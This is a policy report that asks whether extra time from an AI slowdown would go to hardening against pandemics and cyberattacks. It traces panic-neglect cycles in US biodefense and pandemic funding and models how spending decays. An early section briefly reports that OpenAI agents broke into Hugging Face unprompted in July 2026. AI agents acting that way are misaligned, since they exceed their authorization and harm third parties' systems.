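# Panic-Neglect Cycles and Whether a Deliberate AI Slowdown Would Be Used for Defense

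## What a slowdown is supposed to buy, and why some doubt it would be used

In the debate about artificial intelligence, a slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which the most capable AI systems improve. One argument for a slowdown is that if dangerous abilities arrive later, society outside the AI companies has more time to prepare for them. Health agencies could build better systems for spotting outbreaks, and utilities could replace software that attackers know how to break into. Lasting changes like these, called hardening, make attacks less likely to succeed and outbreaks less likely to spread, or reduce the harm when they do.

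Some doubt this reason because of how societies have funded protection so far. Funding to stop epidemics and cyberattacks has tended to jump after a disaster and fall back when attention fades, a pattern called the panic-neglect cycle. If defense is funded this way, a few extra quiet years might only prolong the neglect.

### How much slowing, and for what

Proposals for slowing AI differ greatly in how much time they would gain. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, describes a world that holds off superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people in every way, until 2040. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), one of the scenario's writers, wants a pause (a slowdown to zero) as soon as possible. Governments would then try to negotiate an international deal. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years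 of slowdown.

Lifland was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems building their own successors. In 2026, this milder course is called pacing, a managed slowdown that sets a rate of progress without halting it.

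The phrase in Amodei's title is also the title of an open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By September, it had been signed by 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would require, because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explain what the time would be for in a single clause: "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Security measures could mean better defenses at hospitals and water plants or better protection for the AI companies' own models, but the signers do not specify which, or who would pay.

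Amodei (2026) was more definite in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, and gave two reasons for coming round to a slower pace. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down.

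When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought the idea made little sense because nobody had a good explanation of what the extra time was for. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. The models of 2026 are worth studying, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend). He also welcomes more time for public deliberation, but he mainly wants the time for alignment.

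People had earlier worried that alignment researchers would waste the time a slowdown gave them. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the period before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers had years to work but nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they did theory, and according to the essay, the research was pretty bad. If Amodei is right about current models, that objection is much weaker now.

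Hardening has never had this problem. Stockpiling masks and replacing old hospital software would already have been sensible in 2023, so defenders would have useful work to do during a slowdown, even if they made little use of it.

A more likely reason is that the people who control the pace of AI development are mostly not the people who would have to do the defending. An AI company that slows down can move its own researchers and computers onto alignment the same week, but it cannot install a software fix at a county hospital or keep a vaccine plant on standby. Those jobs fall to legislatures, health agencies, utilities and the maintainers of widely used software, many of whom are volunteers. A slowdown at an AI company does not make any of them work faster.

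Even writers who would rather strengthen defenses across society than restrict AI acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, favors this approach, which it calls resilience. It attributes the reluctance partly to sclerosis in the US federal government and partly to how much easier it is to justify acting on a few AI companies than on everyone else. Downes (2026) highlights the essay's own statement of the main objection, that resilience needs "action and investment by a much wider set of actors". In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described resilience as the most neglected part of the defenses against AI risk, which also include alignment.

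### What hardening consists of, and who pays

The earliest barrier to an engineered pandemic is screening by the companies that make DNA to order. A screening system compares each ordered sequence with the genes of known dangerous organisms, and staff check the customer's identity before the order ships. The companies bear the cost, and one that screens carefully can lose business to one that does not, so the usual proposal is for governments to require screening by all of them.

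Detection comes next. Laboratories test samples from patients, travelers or sewage for signs of something new, so that officials hear of an outbreak while it is still small. Public health budgets pay for this testing, which in most years finds no outbreak. Governments also pay for stockpiles of masks, antibiotics and vaccines, which expire. Vaccine capacity means factories that can scale up fast, along with research on drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Manufacturers make money by selling doses, so a plant kept ready for an emergency needs a government contract to stay open.

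Cleaner indoor air differs from other measures because it works even against an airborne germ that nobody has identified yet. Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps remove or kill the germs people breathe out. The owner of the school, office or hospital pays for them, while much of the benefit goes to people whom the occupants would otherwise have infected later.

The basic defense in computing is the patch. Somebody finds a flaw, and the software's maintainer writes a correction. Every organization that runs the software then has to install the patch to be protected, often after checking that it does not break something else. Software companies pay for writing patches to their own products, and volunteers write many of the others, but users pay for installing them.

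Some systems are so old that nobody writes patches for them any more. The only real remedy is to replace them, which for a water utility or a hospital can also mean replacing the machines that depend on the software. Patching and replacement both need staff, and a small utility competes for security engineers with banks and technology companies. Its customers or its local government pay for this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds measures that limit the damage once an attacker is in, such as dividing a network into isolated sections and keeping backups offline.

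Bengio and colleagues explain why resilience tends to be underfunded. Its benefits spread widely, so any single hospital or company has reason to spend less than would be good for everyone, and AI developers bear only some of the potential losses from the risks they create. New funding includes $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation pledged to several causes, among them technical work on resilience, and seed grants worth up to £4 million in total from the UK's AI Security Institute. Bengio and colleagues still consider the known investments small next to the money going into AI, where one data center project alone involves pledges of $500 billion over four years. They also warn that there is little evidence yet on how well resilience measures would work against AI-enabled threats in particular, so more funding alone would not guarantee protection.

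### The adaptation buffer

There is another way to give defenders time, which is easy to confuse with a slowdown. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that tried to keep a particular ability, such as help with making smallpox, out of everyone's hands forever would therefore need increasingly intrusive controls, and they would work less and less well.

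Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability in the most advanced models and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread for a while by keeping new models private, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos only to chosen organizations. Researchers can also get better at forecasting which capabilities are coming, so that preparation starts earlier.

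A slowdown delays the arrival of a capability, while measures such as private release delay its spread. Suppose that the ability to attack power grids would appear in the best models in January 2028 and in freely downloadable ones in January 2029. The buffer is a year. If developers keep their models private for longer and manage to hold off the copies until July 2029, it becomes eighteen months. If instead the whole field slows down by a year, both dates move back by a year, the buffer is still twelve months, and the extra time comes before anyone has seen the ability at work. (If only the leading companies slow down and those behind them do not, the buffer could even shrink.)

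This affects whether anyone uses the time, because defenders asking for money during a slowdown have only a forecast to cite, while during a buffer they can point to a model that has the dangerous capability, and some can use it to find their own weaknesses. Neither kind of delay improves defenses by itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* puts delaying access to capabilities that favor attackers and building cyber and public health resilience under separate headings, and a government could easily do the first and neglect the second. Toner acknowledges that even a well-used buffer may be too short if AI moves very fast, or if changing how the operators of critical infrastructure run their security proves extremely hard.

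### The skeptical argument

Put together, these doubts make an argument with four premises:

1. Spending on defense follows alarm and fades when the alarm does.
2. Time without sustained work hardens little.
3. A slowdown would not supply the alarm.
4. Nothing else would keep the work going.

So most of the time gained by slowing AI would not be used for defense, and society would not be much better defended when the dangerous systems came. This doesn't weaken the case for slowing AI to allow more alignment work, because AI companies can do that work whether or not the public is frightened. A slowdown would also still have the benefit of postponing harm.

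We can test the claim that preparedness spending fades after a crisis by looking at budgets. The claim would be doubtful if this spending had stayed well above its pre-crisis level for years, even after press coverage faded. A fall in total spending isn't enough to confirm it, because spending on treating the sick or restoring a broken network should fall once the emergency is over.

The premise about time and work is partly arithmetic. Let H be the level of protection, w the protection that a year's work adds, and d the share that wears out each year. Protection then changes by w − dH a year, and it stops growing when w equals dH. A stockpile of 100 million masks that each last five years needs 20 million new ones a year to stay the same size, and if the government buys only that many, a longer wait adds nothing. The premise is weakest where d is small. A program rewritten in a safer programming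 language stays rewritten, and a good law can last for decades with modest enforcement. The premise would also weaken if AI made the work take much less effort. Bengio and colleagues describe AI agents that find unknown flaws in software, and see promise in using AI to make old, vulnerable code more secure. Defenders would keep such tools during a slowdown. Earlier cases in which somebody gained time and defenders became much stronger without a long campaign would also count against the premise.

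The premise that a slowdown would come without alarm may not hold. Governments seem unlikely to agree to one unless something has frightened them, and the Hugging Face break-in did much to change Amodei's own mind. The premise would fail if incidents of that kind, which reveal a danger without doing much damage, raised defense budgets, or if the announcement of a slowdown did so. A slowdown of a year or two might also end before concern faded, in which case a later drop in spending would hardly matter. The many years that Lifland wants would probably outlast the concern.

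The remaining option is to pay for defense in ways that do not depend on anyone being worried. Legislatures can commit money years ahead or require companies to meet a standard. Governments can promise to buy a vaccine before it exists, and liability law and insurance can make carelessness expensive. The last premise is false if such arrangements have kept preparation going through long stretches when nothing happened. Good evidence would be a program that kept its money for a reason another legislature could copy, rather than because a powerful senator liked it.

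## What a panic-neglect cycle is and how to measure one

The phrase spread from the World Bank in the spring of 2017, when its president, Jim Kim, told the Skoll World Forum in Oxford on 4 April that the world meets pandemics with "panic, neglect, panic, neglect". Kim had a recent example in an insurance fund that the Bank had designed after the 2014 Ebola epidemic to get money quickly to countries with an outbreak. Edwards (2017) reported in *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president* that fifteen donors had backed the idea at first, and only Japan and Germany were left.

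Seven weeks later the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, which the Bank had set up under Peter Sands, published *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017). The group wrote that the world spends heavily on a serious outbreak and then fails to fund preparedness "when the news headlines move on". Later writers differ on whom to credit for the phrase. Richter and Zuercher (2021), in *The Epidemic Failure Cycle hypothesis*, name the World Bank's panel, while Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) names Sands. Jonas (2013) had already described this pattern in *Pandemic Risk*, noting that global concern climbed between 2005 and 2008 and dropped quickly once the 2009 swine flu proved mild.

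Taken literally, the working group's description compares two kinds of spending. The panic half refers to response spending, which goes to an emergency already under way. The neglect half refers to preparedness spending, which is done in advance to prevent an emergency or limit its harm. A government could fit the description by spending heavily on an outbreak while its preparedness budget stayed low throughout. A cycle requires preparedness spending itself to rise after the crisis and then fall.

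### Four quantities

Four quantities describe such a cycle. The baseline is what a government spent on preparedness each year before the crisis. The jump is how far yearly spending then rises above the baseline. The half-life is the time it takes for the temporary part of the jump to shrink by half. The lasting gain is the part of the jump that remains after attention has faded.

Anyone calculating these first has to exclude response spending, such as the $1.6 billion that, by Kim's account, the World Bank put into the Ebola response and recovery. But response spending can be hard to separate from preparedness spending. A laboratory built during an outbreak helps to end it and remains available for the next one. An emergency appropriation, which is money a legislature votes outside the yearly budget to meet a crisis, can pay for both response and preparedness.

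Some preparedness spending should also fall. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness separates one-off costs, such as a new laboratory or specialized training, from recurrent running costs. It advises donors to concentrate on one-off costs in poorer countries and to have those countries take over the recurrent costs where they can. A drop in spending after a laboratory is built is not a sign of neglect if someone still pays the technicians, but total spending doesn't show whether anyone does.

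Whether spending appears to follow a panic-neglect cycle can depend on the unit used to measure it. The Brookings essay gives estimates of donor spending on health work that benefits many countries at once, a category much wider than pandemic preparedness. In constant dollars, this spending was $5.9 billion in 2013, $7.3 billion in 2015 and $7.0 billion in 2017, so nearly four-fifths of the increase remained two years after the peak. As a share of all health aid, it rose from 23 percent to 29 percent, then fell to 24 percent because total health aid had grown. The researchers interpret this as panic followed by neglect, saying that pandemic funding drove the rise and that donors did not sustain it. But their pandemic category combines preparedness with response, and spending on the Ebola response would have fallen anyway as the outbreak subsided.

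The lasting gain takes the longest to measure. If the temporary part of a spending increase halves every two years, an eighth of it remains after six, and an analyst who stops measuring then could mistake that remainder for a permanent increase. But if the analyst waits longer, another outbreak may raise spending again before the effect of the last one has worn off. Swine flu came in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020, with bird flu and Zika scares in between.

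### Similar ideas

Political scientists had studied waves of public concern long before 2017. In a 1972 article on ecology, Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. First, a problem exists but few people notice it. Second, the public discovers it with alarm and is eager to solve it. Third, people realize what real progress would require. Fourth, interest gradually declines. In the fifth, "post-problem" stage, the issue gets less attention than at its height but usually more than before its discovery.

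Downs was describing attention, and spending need not follow it. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) points out that Downs left unclear whether governments act before the public loses interest. The order matters because a legislature that acts first will already have created agencies and programs, whose employees and beneficiaries will defend them after everyone else has stopped caring.

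John Kingdon argued in 1984 that a government can act only when a recognized problem, an available solution and a favorable political mood come together, which he called a "policy window". A disaster can help bring them together. Thomas Birkland later defined such "focusing events" more narrowly, as events that are sudden and relatively rare, do harm or reveal a possible future harm, concentrate that harm on a particular place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, argues that COVID-19 fits this definition badly because it unfolded slowly, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one area.

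Neither idea implies that the change will later be reversed. As DeLeo and colleagues recount, the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11 changed aviation security around the world. A law can remain in force after the window closes, so windows are one way for a crisis to produce a lasting gain. Birkland's definition also allows for incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. But DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which single events tended not to open windows, while repeated experience of the same problem was more likely to do so.

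*Fear, Apathy, and the Ebola Crisis* (Price-Smith and Porreca, 2016) describes a "fear/apathy cycle" that is closer to the panic-neglect cycle but concerns psychology. It attributes the cycle to two mental habits, the availability heuristic and probability neglect. In the first, people judge a danger by the examples that come to mind most easily. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had ended quickly, so officials may have expected the same in 2014. In the second, people fix on the best or worst outcome and ignore the likelihood of everything between. These habits can produce complacency one year and terror the next. The fear phase includes forced quarantines and suspended rights, so a country could go through the whole cycle without changing its preparedness budget.

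Richter and Zuercher add two phases to panic and neglect to make an "epidemic failure cycle". Denial precedes the panic, with leaders insisting that everything is under control, and a period of analysis and self-criticism follows it. They illustrate the cycle with two responses that went badly, to Ebola in 2014 and to COVID-19. Without successful responses for comparison, it is hard to tell which phases cause failure and which are common to every epidemic. The self-criticism phase is still useful to include because that is when commissions write their recommendations. According to Sands, all the main reviews after Ebola agreed on three priorities, including stronger national preparedness, so neglect can apparently set in even when experts have agreed in writing on what to do.

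One reason neglect follows panic is the preparedness paradox, in which successful prevention looks unnecessary afterward. Sands wrote in the working group's preface that funding is hard to sustain because "the mark of success is that nothing happens". The public policy scholar Ashley Fox gives the example of SARS and MERS, dangerous coronaviruses that health workers contained with great effort. People remembered that the viruses were contained but overlooked the work it took, which may have given them false confidence about COVID-19.

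Malaria is better evidence for the paradox, because governments took the protection away and the disease came back. The Brookings essay counts 75 resurgences in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s, most of them after policymakers withdrew funding from programs that seemed to have malaria under control. This kind of neglect can happen without a panic before it. The loss of interest after 2009 had a different cause, since swine flu was milder than people had feared. After ten quiet years, a health minister often cannot tell whether the defenses worked, which would justify their budget, or the country was just lucky.

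### Cycle or ratchet

In a pure panic-neglect cycle, spending returns to its old baseline after every crisis, so the lasting gain is zero. In a ratchet, spending falls after each peak but settles above its previous baseline. Suppose a country spends 2 units a year on preparedness, then settles at 3 after one crisis and at 4 after the next. Its health officials would reasonably complain of neglect when their budgets were cut after both peaks, yet the country would end up spending twice as much as when it started.

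Peters and Hogwood found an "asymmetric" cycle, something like a ratchet, in how the US government reorganizes itself. They counted 2,071 times between 1933 and 1982 that the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had at least one clear peak decade. In five areas where they examined both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

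This is decent evidence that government involvement rarely returns to its earlier level, but we can learn little from it about money. Abolishing an agency counts as activity, as founding one does, although the number of new organizations also tended to be higher after the peak. Defense, one of the five areas, peaked during the Second World War, and the only earlier years available for comparison are 1933 to 1939. Education, another of the five, was busiest in the 1970s by the paper's figures, but that was the last decade covered, so there is no later period to compare.

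The skeptical argument can still hold if spending settles slightly higher after a panic than it was before, provided the new level is still far below what serious hardening would cost.

### An invented example

An invented example shows how much these quantities matter to anyone hoping to gain time for defense. Suppose a country spends b a year on preparedness in normal times. A crisis initially adds p a year, and this addition halves every h years. After s years, the country is spending at a rate of b + p·2^(-s/h) a year. Flood insurance purchases also surge after a flood and then fade, though real decay need not be this regular.

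Now a slowdown postpones a dangerous AI system by D years. The delay runs from the date when the system would have arrived, t years after the crisis, to the date when it does arrive. Spending during the delay adds up to:

bD + p·2^(-t/h)·(h/ln 2)·(1 − 2^(-D/h))

The term bD is the ordinary budget over the whole delay. In the other term, p·2^(-t/h) is what remains of the jump when the delay starts, and the factors after it add up that remainder as it shrinks during the delay.

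Take b = 2, p = 10, h = 2 and D = 1, with money in billions of dollars. If the delay starts at once, the country spends about 10.5 during the extra year. If it starts six years after the crisis, the country spends about 3.1, not much more than the 2 it would spend in a year without a crisis. In a ratchet, part of the jump becomes permanent. If that part is 3, b rises to 5 and p falls to 7, so the peak stays the same.

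| Start of the one-year delay | Spending if the whole jump fades | Spending if 3 of the 10 last |
|---|---|---|
| At the crisis | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| 3 years later | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 6 years later | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 12 years later | 2.1 | 5.1 |

The lasting gain has almost no effect on spending right after the crisis. After six years it nearly doubles spending, and after twelve years the floor makes up almost all of the spending that remains.

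The extra time from a slowdown adopted during a panic may also come after the panic has faded. Suppose a scare persuades governments to slow AI immediately, when the dangerous system is three years away. A one-year delay means that it arrives in four years. The delay adds only the fourth year's spending, which is 5.0 if the whole jump fades, because the money from the first three years would have been spent before the system arrived anyway.

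The temporary money can never total more than p·h/ln 2, however long a slowdown lasts. That limit is about 29 here, and half of it arrives in the first two years. Spending would total about 48 over a ten-year delay that starts at the crisis. Another ten years would add about 21, of which 20 is the ordinary budget. For a slowdown as long as the one Lifland wants, the ordinary budget would matter much more than the height of the panic.

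These figures all measure money, and for several reasons protection might not rise and fall with spending. Agencies may be unable to absorb a sudden increase because they first have to hire people and find suppliers. If the country could put only 5 a year to good use and the rest lapsed, the year right after the crisis would bring 5 of useful spending instead of 10.5, while the year that starts six years later would still bring 3.1. An early delay would then have a much smaller advantage. If agencies could carry unspent money forward, they would have more to spend in later years than the table shows.

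Other projects fail if the money stops halfway. A vaccine that loses its funding before the last trial protects nobody, yet the formula includes every dollar spent on it. Even the expectation of cuts can do harm. Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, writing in Think Global Health, cite work on how unpredictable aid makes it hard for governments to plan and leaves finance ministries wary of long-term health commitments. A short surge of funding could easily buy less protection than the same sum spread evenly over time.

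A country can also spend steadily on the wrong things. DeLeo and colleagues note that many policies adopted after disasters give existing programs more money without examining how well they worked. Researchers writing in Think Global Health cite cross-country comparisons in which traditional measures of preparedness, such as health-care capacity, had no meaningful connection with how countries fared against COVID-19. Trust in government was more closely related to infections and vaccine uptake, but a health agency cannot order people to trust the government in the year after an outbreak.

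## Pandemic preparedness funding from SARS to the eve of COVID-19

In the autumn of 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and two senators, and five people died. Until then the United States had spent little on defending civilians against biological weapons. The federal health department, Health and Human Services (HHS), had $294 million for biodefense in fiscal year 2001, $2.9 billion in 2002 and about $4 billion a year from 2003 to 2005, according to the chart *HHS Biodefense Funding*. (US fiscal years start in October of the previous calendar year.) The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) attributes the increase to fear within the Bush administration, which was convinced that terrorists would strike again, next time with germs, chemicals or a small radiological device.

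Most of this money remained as the years passed without a second attack, so the first premise of the skeptical argument does not hold everywhere. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, found that HHS still had $3.9 billion for biodefense in 2012. Prices had risen by about a quarter since 2003, but roughly three-quarters of the original increase remained after adjusting for inflation. Excluding Project BioShield, a ten-year fund for buying drugs and vaccines, the total across all federal agencies was $5.8 billion in 2006 and $5.6 billion in 2012.

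Sell and Watson separate programs that serve only biodefense from those with other uses, such as basic research on how infections cause disease. Between 2006 and 2012, yearly funding fell 29 percent for the biodefense-only programs and 2 percent for the mixed ones. The mixed programs made up about nine-tenths of total funding, which is probably why the total held up. Scientists and patients support research on infections even when few people are worried about a biological attack.

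The mixed programs are also a reason to be careful with the total, because Sell and Watson count a program's whole budget even when biodefense is a secondary aim. They also warn that agencies had merged some biodefense programs into larger budget lines, which makes the funding look higher than it was.

Their center, which later moved to Johns Hopkins University, widened its yearly funding count in 2014 to all of "health security", including pandemic flu, chemical accidents and nuclear terrorism. The president's proposed budget for 2015 came to $12.5 billion by this count. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, used budgeted amounts to project a total of $12.9 billion for 2017, almost $800 million less than the year before. They complain of cuts to many programs over the previous decade. But even if the full drop occurred, totals between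 $12.5 billion and $13.7 billion are closer to level funding than to a collapse. About a tenth of the 2017 money was for pandemic flu and emerging diseases. More than half was for general programs, many of which would also help in a pandemic.

Estimates based on a president's budget proposal can also be too low. According to a tally by the minority staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee, President Trump requested $4.75 billion in 2020 funding for the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which pays for much of the country's research on dangerous germs. Congress approved $5.88 billion, more than the year before.

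### Grants to states and hospitals

Two programs fit the story of neglect much better. The first is a set of grants from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that help state and local health departments pay the people who investigate outbreaks and run tests. After 2001, the grants quickly enabled many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories to upgrade their equipment, hire staff and offer service around the clock, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of such laboratories in three countries. The second is the Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals train and plan together for a surge of patients.

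*The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (Farberman, McKillop and colleagues, 2020) reports that the CDC grants fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, and the hospital program from $515 million in 2004 to $275.5 million in 2020. Congress passed the 2020 budget just before COVID-19 became known. After adjusting for inflation, the declines are larger. The Coalition for Health Funding's *New Report Shows Uneven COVID-19 Response Was Years in the Making* puts them at nearly 50 percent for the CDC grants since 2002 and over 60 percent for the hospital program since 2003. In 2020 dollars, the grants fell from about $1.35 billion to $675 million and the hospital program from about $725 million to $275.5 million.

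Still, the funding declined slowly. If it had fallen at a constant rate, the CDC grants would have halved about every 18 years and the hospital program about every 12, compared with every two years in the invented example above. Both programs also remained far larger than anything that existed before the attacks. HHS's entire biodefense budget for 2001 was about $430 million in 2020 dollars, less than half of what these two programs received in 2020.

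New outbreaks did little to restore this funding. President Obama's budget for 2014 proposed cutting the hospital program by $122.5 million, and Congress largely agreed. In the autumn of 2014 a man with Ebola went to a Dallas hospital, and two of his nurses caught it. By early 2018 the program was getting about $250 million. The CDC grants rose from $660 million in 2017 to $670 million in 2018 and $675 million in 2019, according to the *FY2019 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education Appropriations Summary* (2018) from NACCHO, which represents local health departments. Those increases were smaller than inflation.

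In New Jersey, federal money for hospital preparedness fell from $11 million in 2010 to $5.5 million in 2018, and the Inquirer reports that hospitals there kept smaller emergency stocks and trained less. According to *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*, the shrinking grants also made it harder for the program to persuade hospital executives to take part, which it depends on. Because the money depended on a yearly vote, local coalitions also could not plan far ahead or invest in anything that took long to build.

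The national stockpile remained funded after the 2009 flu pandemic even as its supply of high-filtration masks stayed depleted, a shortage that its total budget would not reveal. Officials handed out about 85 million of the masks during the pandemic and never replaced most of them. The stockpile's budget request for 2014 was $510 million, but much of its budget in those years went to drugs and vaccines against anthrax and smallpox.

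Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins center, told a Senate committee in January 2018 that years of preparation had improved care after smaller disasters but had not readied the country for a large outbreak of a contagious disease. His testimony, Inglesby (2018), *Facing 21st Century Public Health Threats*, cites the Boston Marathon bombing, which injured 264 people. Twenty-seven hospitals treated them, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. But the country had no plan for treating large numbers of contagious patients, he said, and caring for even one Ebola patient had been very hard.

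### SARS, two flus, Ebola and Zika

SARS, a coronavirus that spread from southern China in 2003, arrived while US biodefense spending was rising after the anthrax attacks. Congress added only about $16 million for the CDC's work on it. Because the United States had few cases and no deaths, and biodefense spending was rising anyway, SARS had no visible effect of its own on the American budget.

Avian flu led the U.S. government to spend heavily on preparedness, although the disease never became a pandemic. The H5N1 strain killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security*, by Michaud, Moss and Kates, counts 850 cases worldwide between 2003 and 2016. In November 2005, a few months after Hurricane Katrina had made the government look unprepared for disasters, President Bush asked for $7.1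 billion to prepare for a pandemic. Congress approved $6.1 billion in two installments. Nearly all of it was for preparedness, since there was no epidemic to respond to. The money paid for antiviral drugs, faster ways of making vaccine and state planning.

Some of this was useful when H1N1 swine flu appeared in 2009, because the federal government could send the states about 11 million courses of antivirals from its stockpile. Congress voted a further $7.65 billion for the new pandemic, most of it to buy and administer vaccine. Since that money was for responding to the pandemic, the end of the spending was not a sign of neglect.

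Michaud and colleagues added up US funding for the main programs that help other countries find and contain outbreaks. The total was $390 million in 2006 and $402 million in 2017, a fall of about 15 percent after inflation. In between, it jumped with each scare and came back down. Funding for this work at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) peaked at $201 million in 2010, just after swine flu, and fell to less than $60 million the next year. The total obscures this small panic-neglect cycle at USAID because a Defense Department program to secure laboratories and detect outbreaks overseas grew from $70 million in 2006 to $214 million in 2017.

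Ebola brought the largest spike in funding. The epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people, and in December 2014 Congress passed an emergency appropriation of about $5.4 billion. KFF's *The U.S. Response to Ebola* shows that 69 percent went abroad, 21 percent to the domestic response and 10 percent to research and development. The international share included $909 million for strengthening other countries' defenses against outbreaks in general, so about a sixth of the appropriation was clearly preparedness. Some of the domestic money was too, such as the funding for ten regional units to treat highly contagious patients. Inglesby thought the units were a smart idea, though most could take only a couple of patients at a time.

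Appropriations for overseas work then fell from $1.34 billion in 2015 to $402 million in 2017, but agencies could spend the money in later years. The CDC had until the end of 2019 to use its $597 million. If it spread that evenly, it had about $120 million a year on top of a regular budget of less than $60 million for the same work. Michaud and colleagues worried about what would happen when the money ran out. Farberman and colleagues report that for 2020, Congress replaced expiring global health security money at the CDC with annual funds. This gain was modest but lasting, and it came five years after the alarm.

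The White House office that was supposed to oversee such work did not last as long. Obama's staff set it up in the National Security Council after the Ebola epidemic, and Watson and Watson urged the incoming administration to have a dedicated leader for health security there. In May 2018 the national security adviser, John Bolton, merged the office into another one.

This system works badly when legislators disagree, as they did over Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects. Obama asked for $1.9 billion in February 2016, and Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, more than 230 days later by Inglesby's count. Meanwhile, the administration moved $589 million from other uses, including $510 million from Ebola work. The CDC also took about $44 million from its preparedness grants to the states, money that Congress later restored. In Farberman and colleagues'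 view, the government habitually pays for each emergency partly by borrowing from the regular public health budget.

Inglesby asked senators for a standing fund of $500 million to $1 billion that officials could draw on as soon as they declared an emergency. Congress created a reserve fund in 2019, but with only $50 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. National Health Security*.

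| Shock | Spending counted | Before | Peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | HHS biodefense | $294 million (2001) | about $4 billion (2003–05) | $3.9 billion (2012) |
| SARS, 2003 | Emergency money for the CDC | none | $16 million (2003) | none |
| Avian flu, 2005–06 | US pandemic flu preparedness | about $100 million, for vaccine supply (2005) | $6.1 billion (2006) | $950 million, with other emerging diseases (2015 proposal) |
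| Swine flu, 2009 | US global health security | $376 million (2008) | $486 million (2010) | $366 million (2013) |
| Ebola, 2014 | US global health security | $366 million (2013) | $1.34 billion (2015) | $402 million (2017) |
| Zika, 2016 | US global health security | $433 million, without Ebola money (2015) | $552 million (2016) | $402 million (2017) |

The rows measure different things, so we can compare their trends but not their amounts. After swine flu, Ebola and Zika, annual appropriations were back near their old level within three years.

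### Coronavirus research after SARS

The usual example of neglect in science is the failure to finish a SARS vaccine. Health workers stopped SARS in the summer of 2003 by isolating patients and tracing their contacts, after 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. Researchers had already begun developing vaccines, and at least two reached human trials. The Chinese company Sinovac tested a killed-virus vaccine in 36 volunteers. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave ten volunteers a DNA vaccine carrying the gene for the virus's spike protein. Both vaccines produced antibodies without serious side effects, but neither went beyond these trials.

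Money was only part of the reason. A vaccine trial compares how many people fall ill with and without the vaccine, and after 2004 nobody was catching SARS, so a trial could not show whether a vaccine worked. Barnsley, an analyst at Policy Cures Research, which tracks research funding, describes the same problem with Ebola. Johnson & Johnson began testing a vaccine in July 2015 and planned to finish one trial by November 2016, but it kept pushing the date back as cases ran out, and the trial ended in July 2019. SARS vaccines also had a safety problem. Some vaccinated animals developed lung damage when researchers later exposed them to the virus, so each candidate needed slow, careful work, and no company could expect to sell the resulting vaccine.

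Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, vaccine scientists in Houston, tried to avoid the lung damage by using only the part of the spike that attaches to human cells. By 2016 their group had manufactured a batch fit for human trials, but they could not find anyone to pay for the trials, and the vaccine went into a freezer. This was plainly neglect, because the expensive early work was done and a first safety trial is cheap by the standards of drug development. How much the world lost is less clear. The virus that causes COVID-19 is related to the SARS virus but differs a good deal in the part of the spike that Hotez and Bottazzi used, so their vaccine might have given weak protection or none. Safety data from people would still have helped later vaccine developers.

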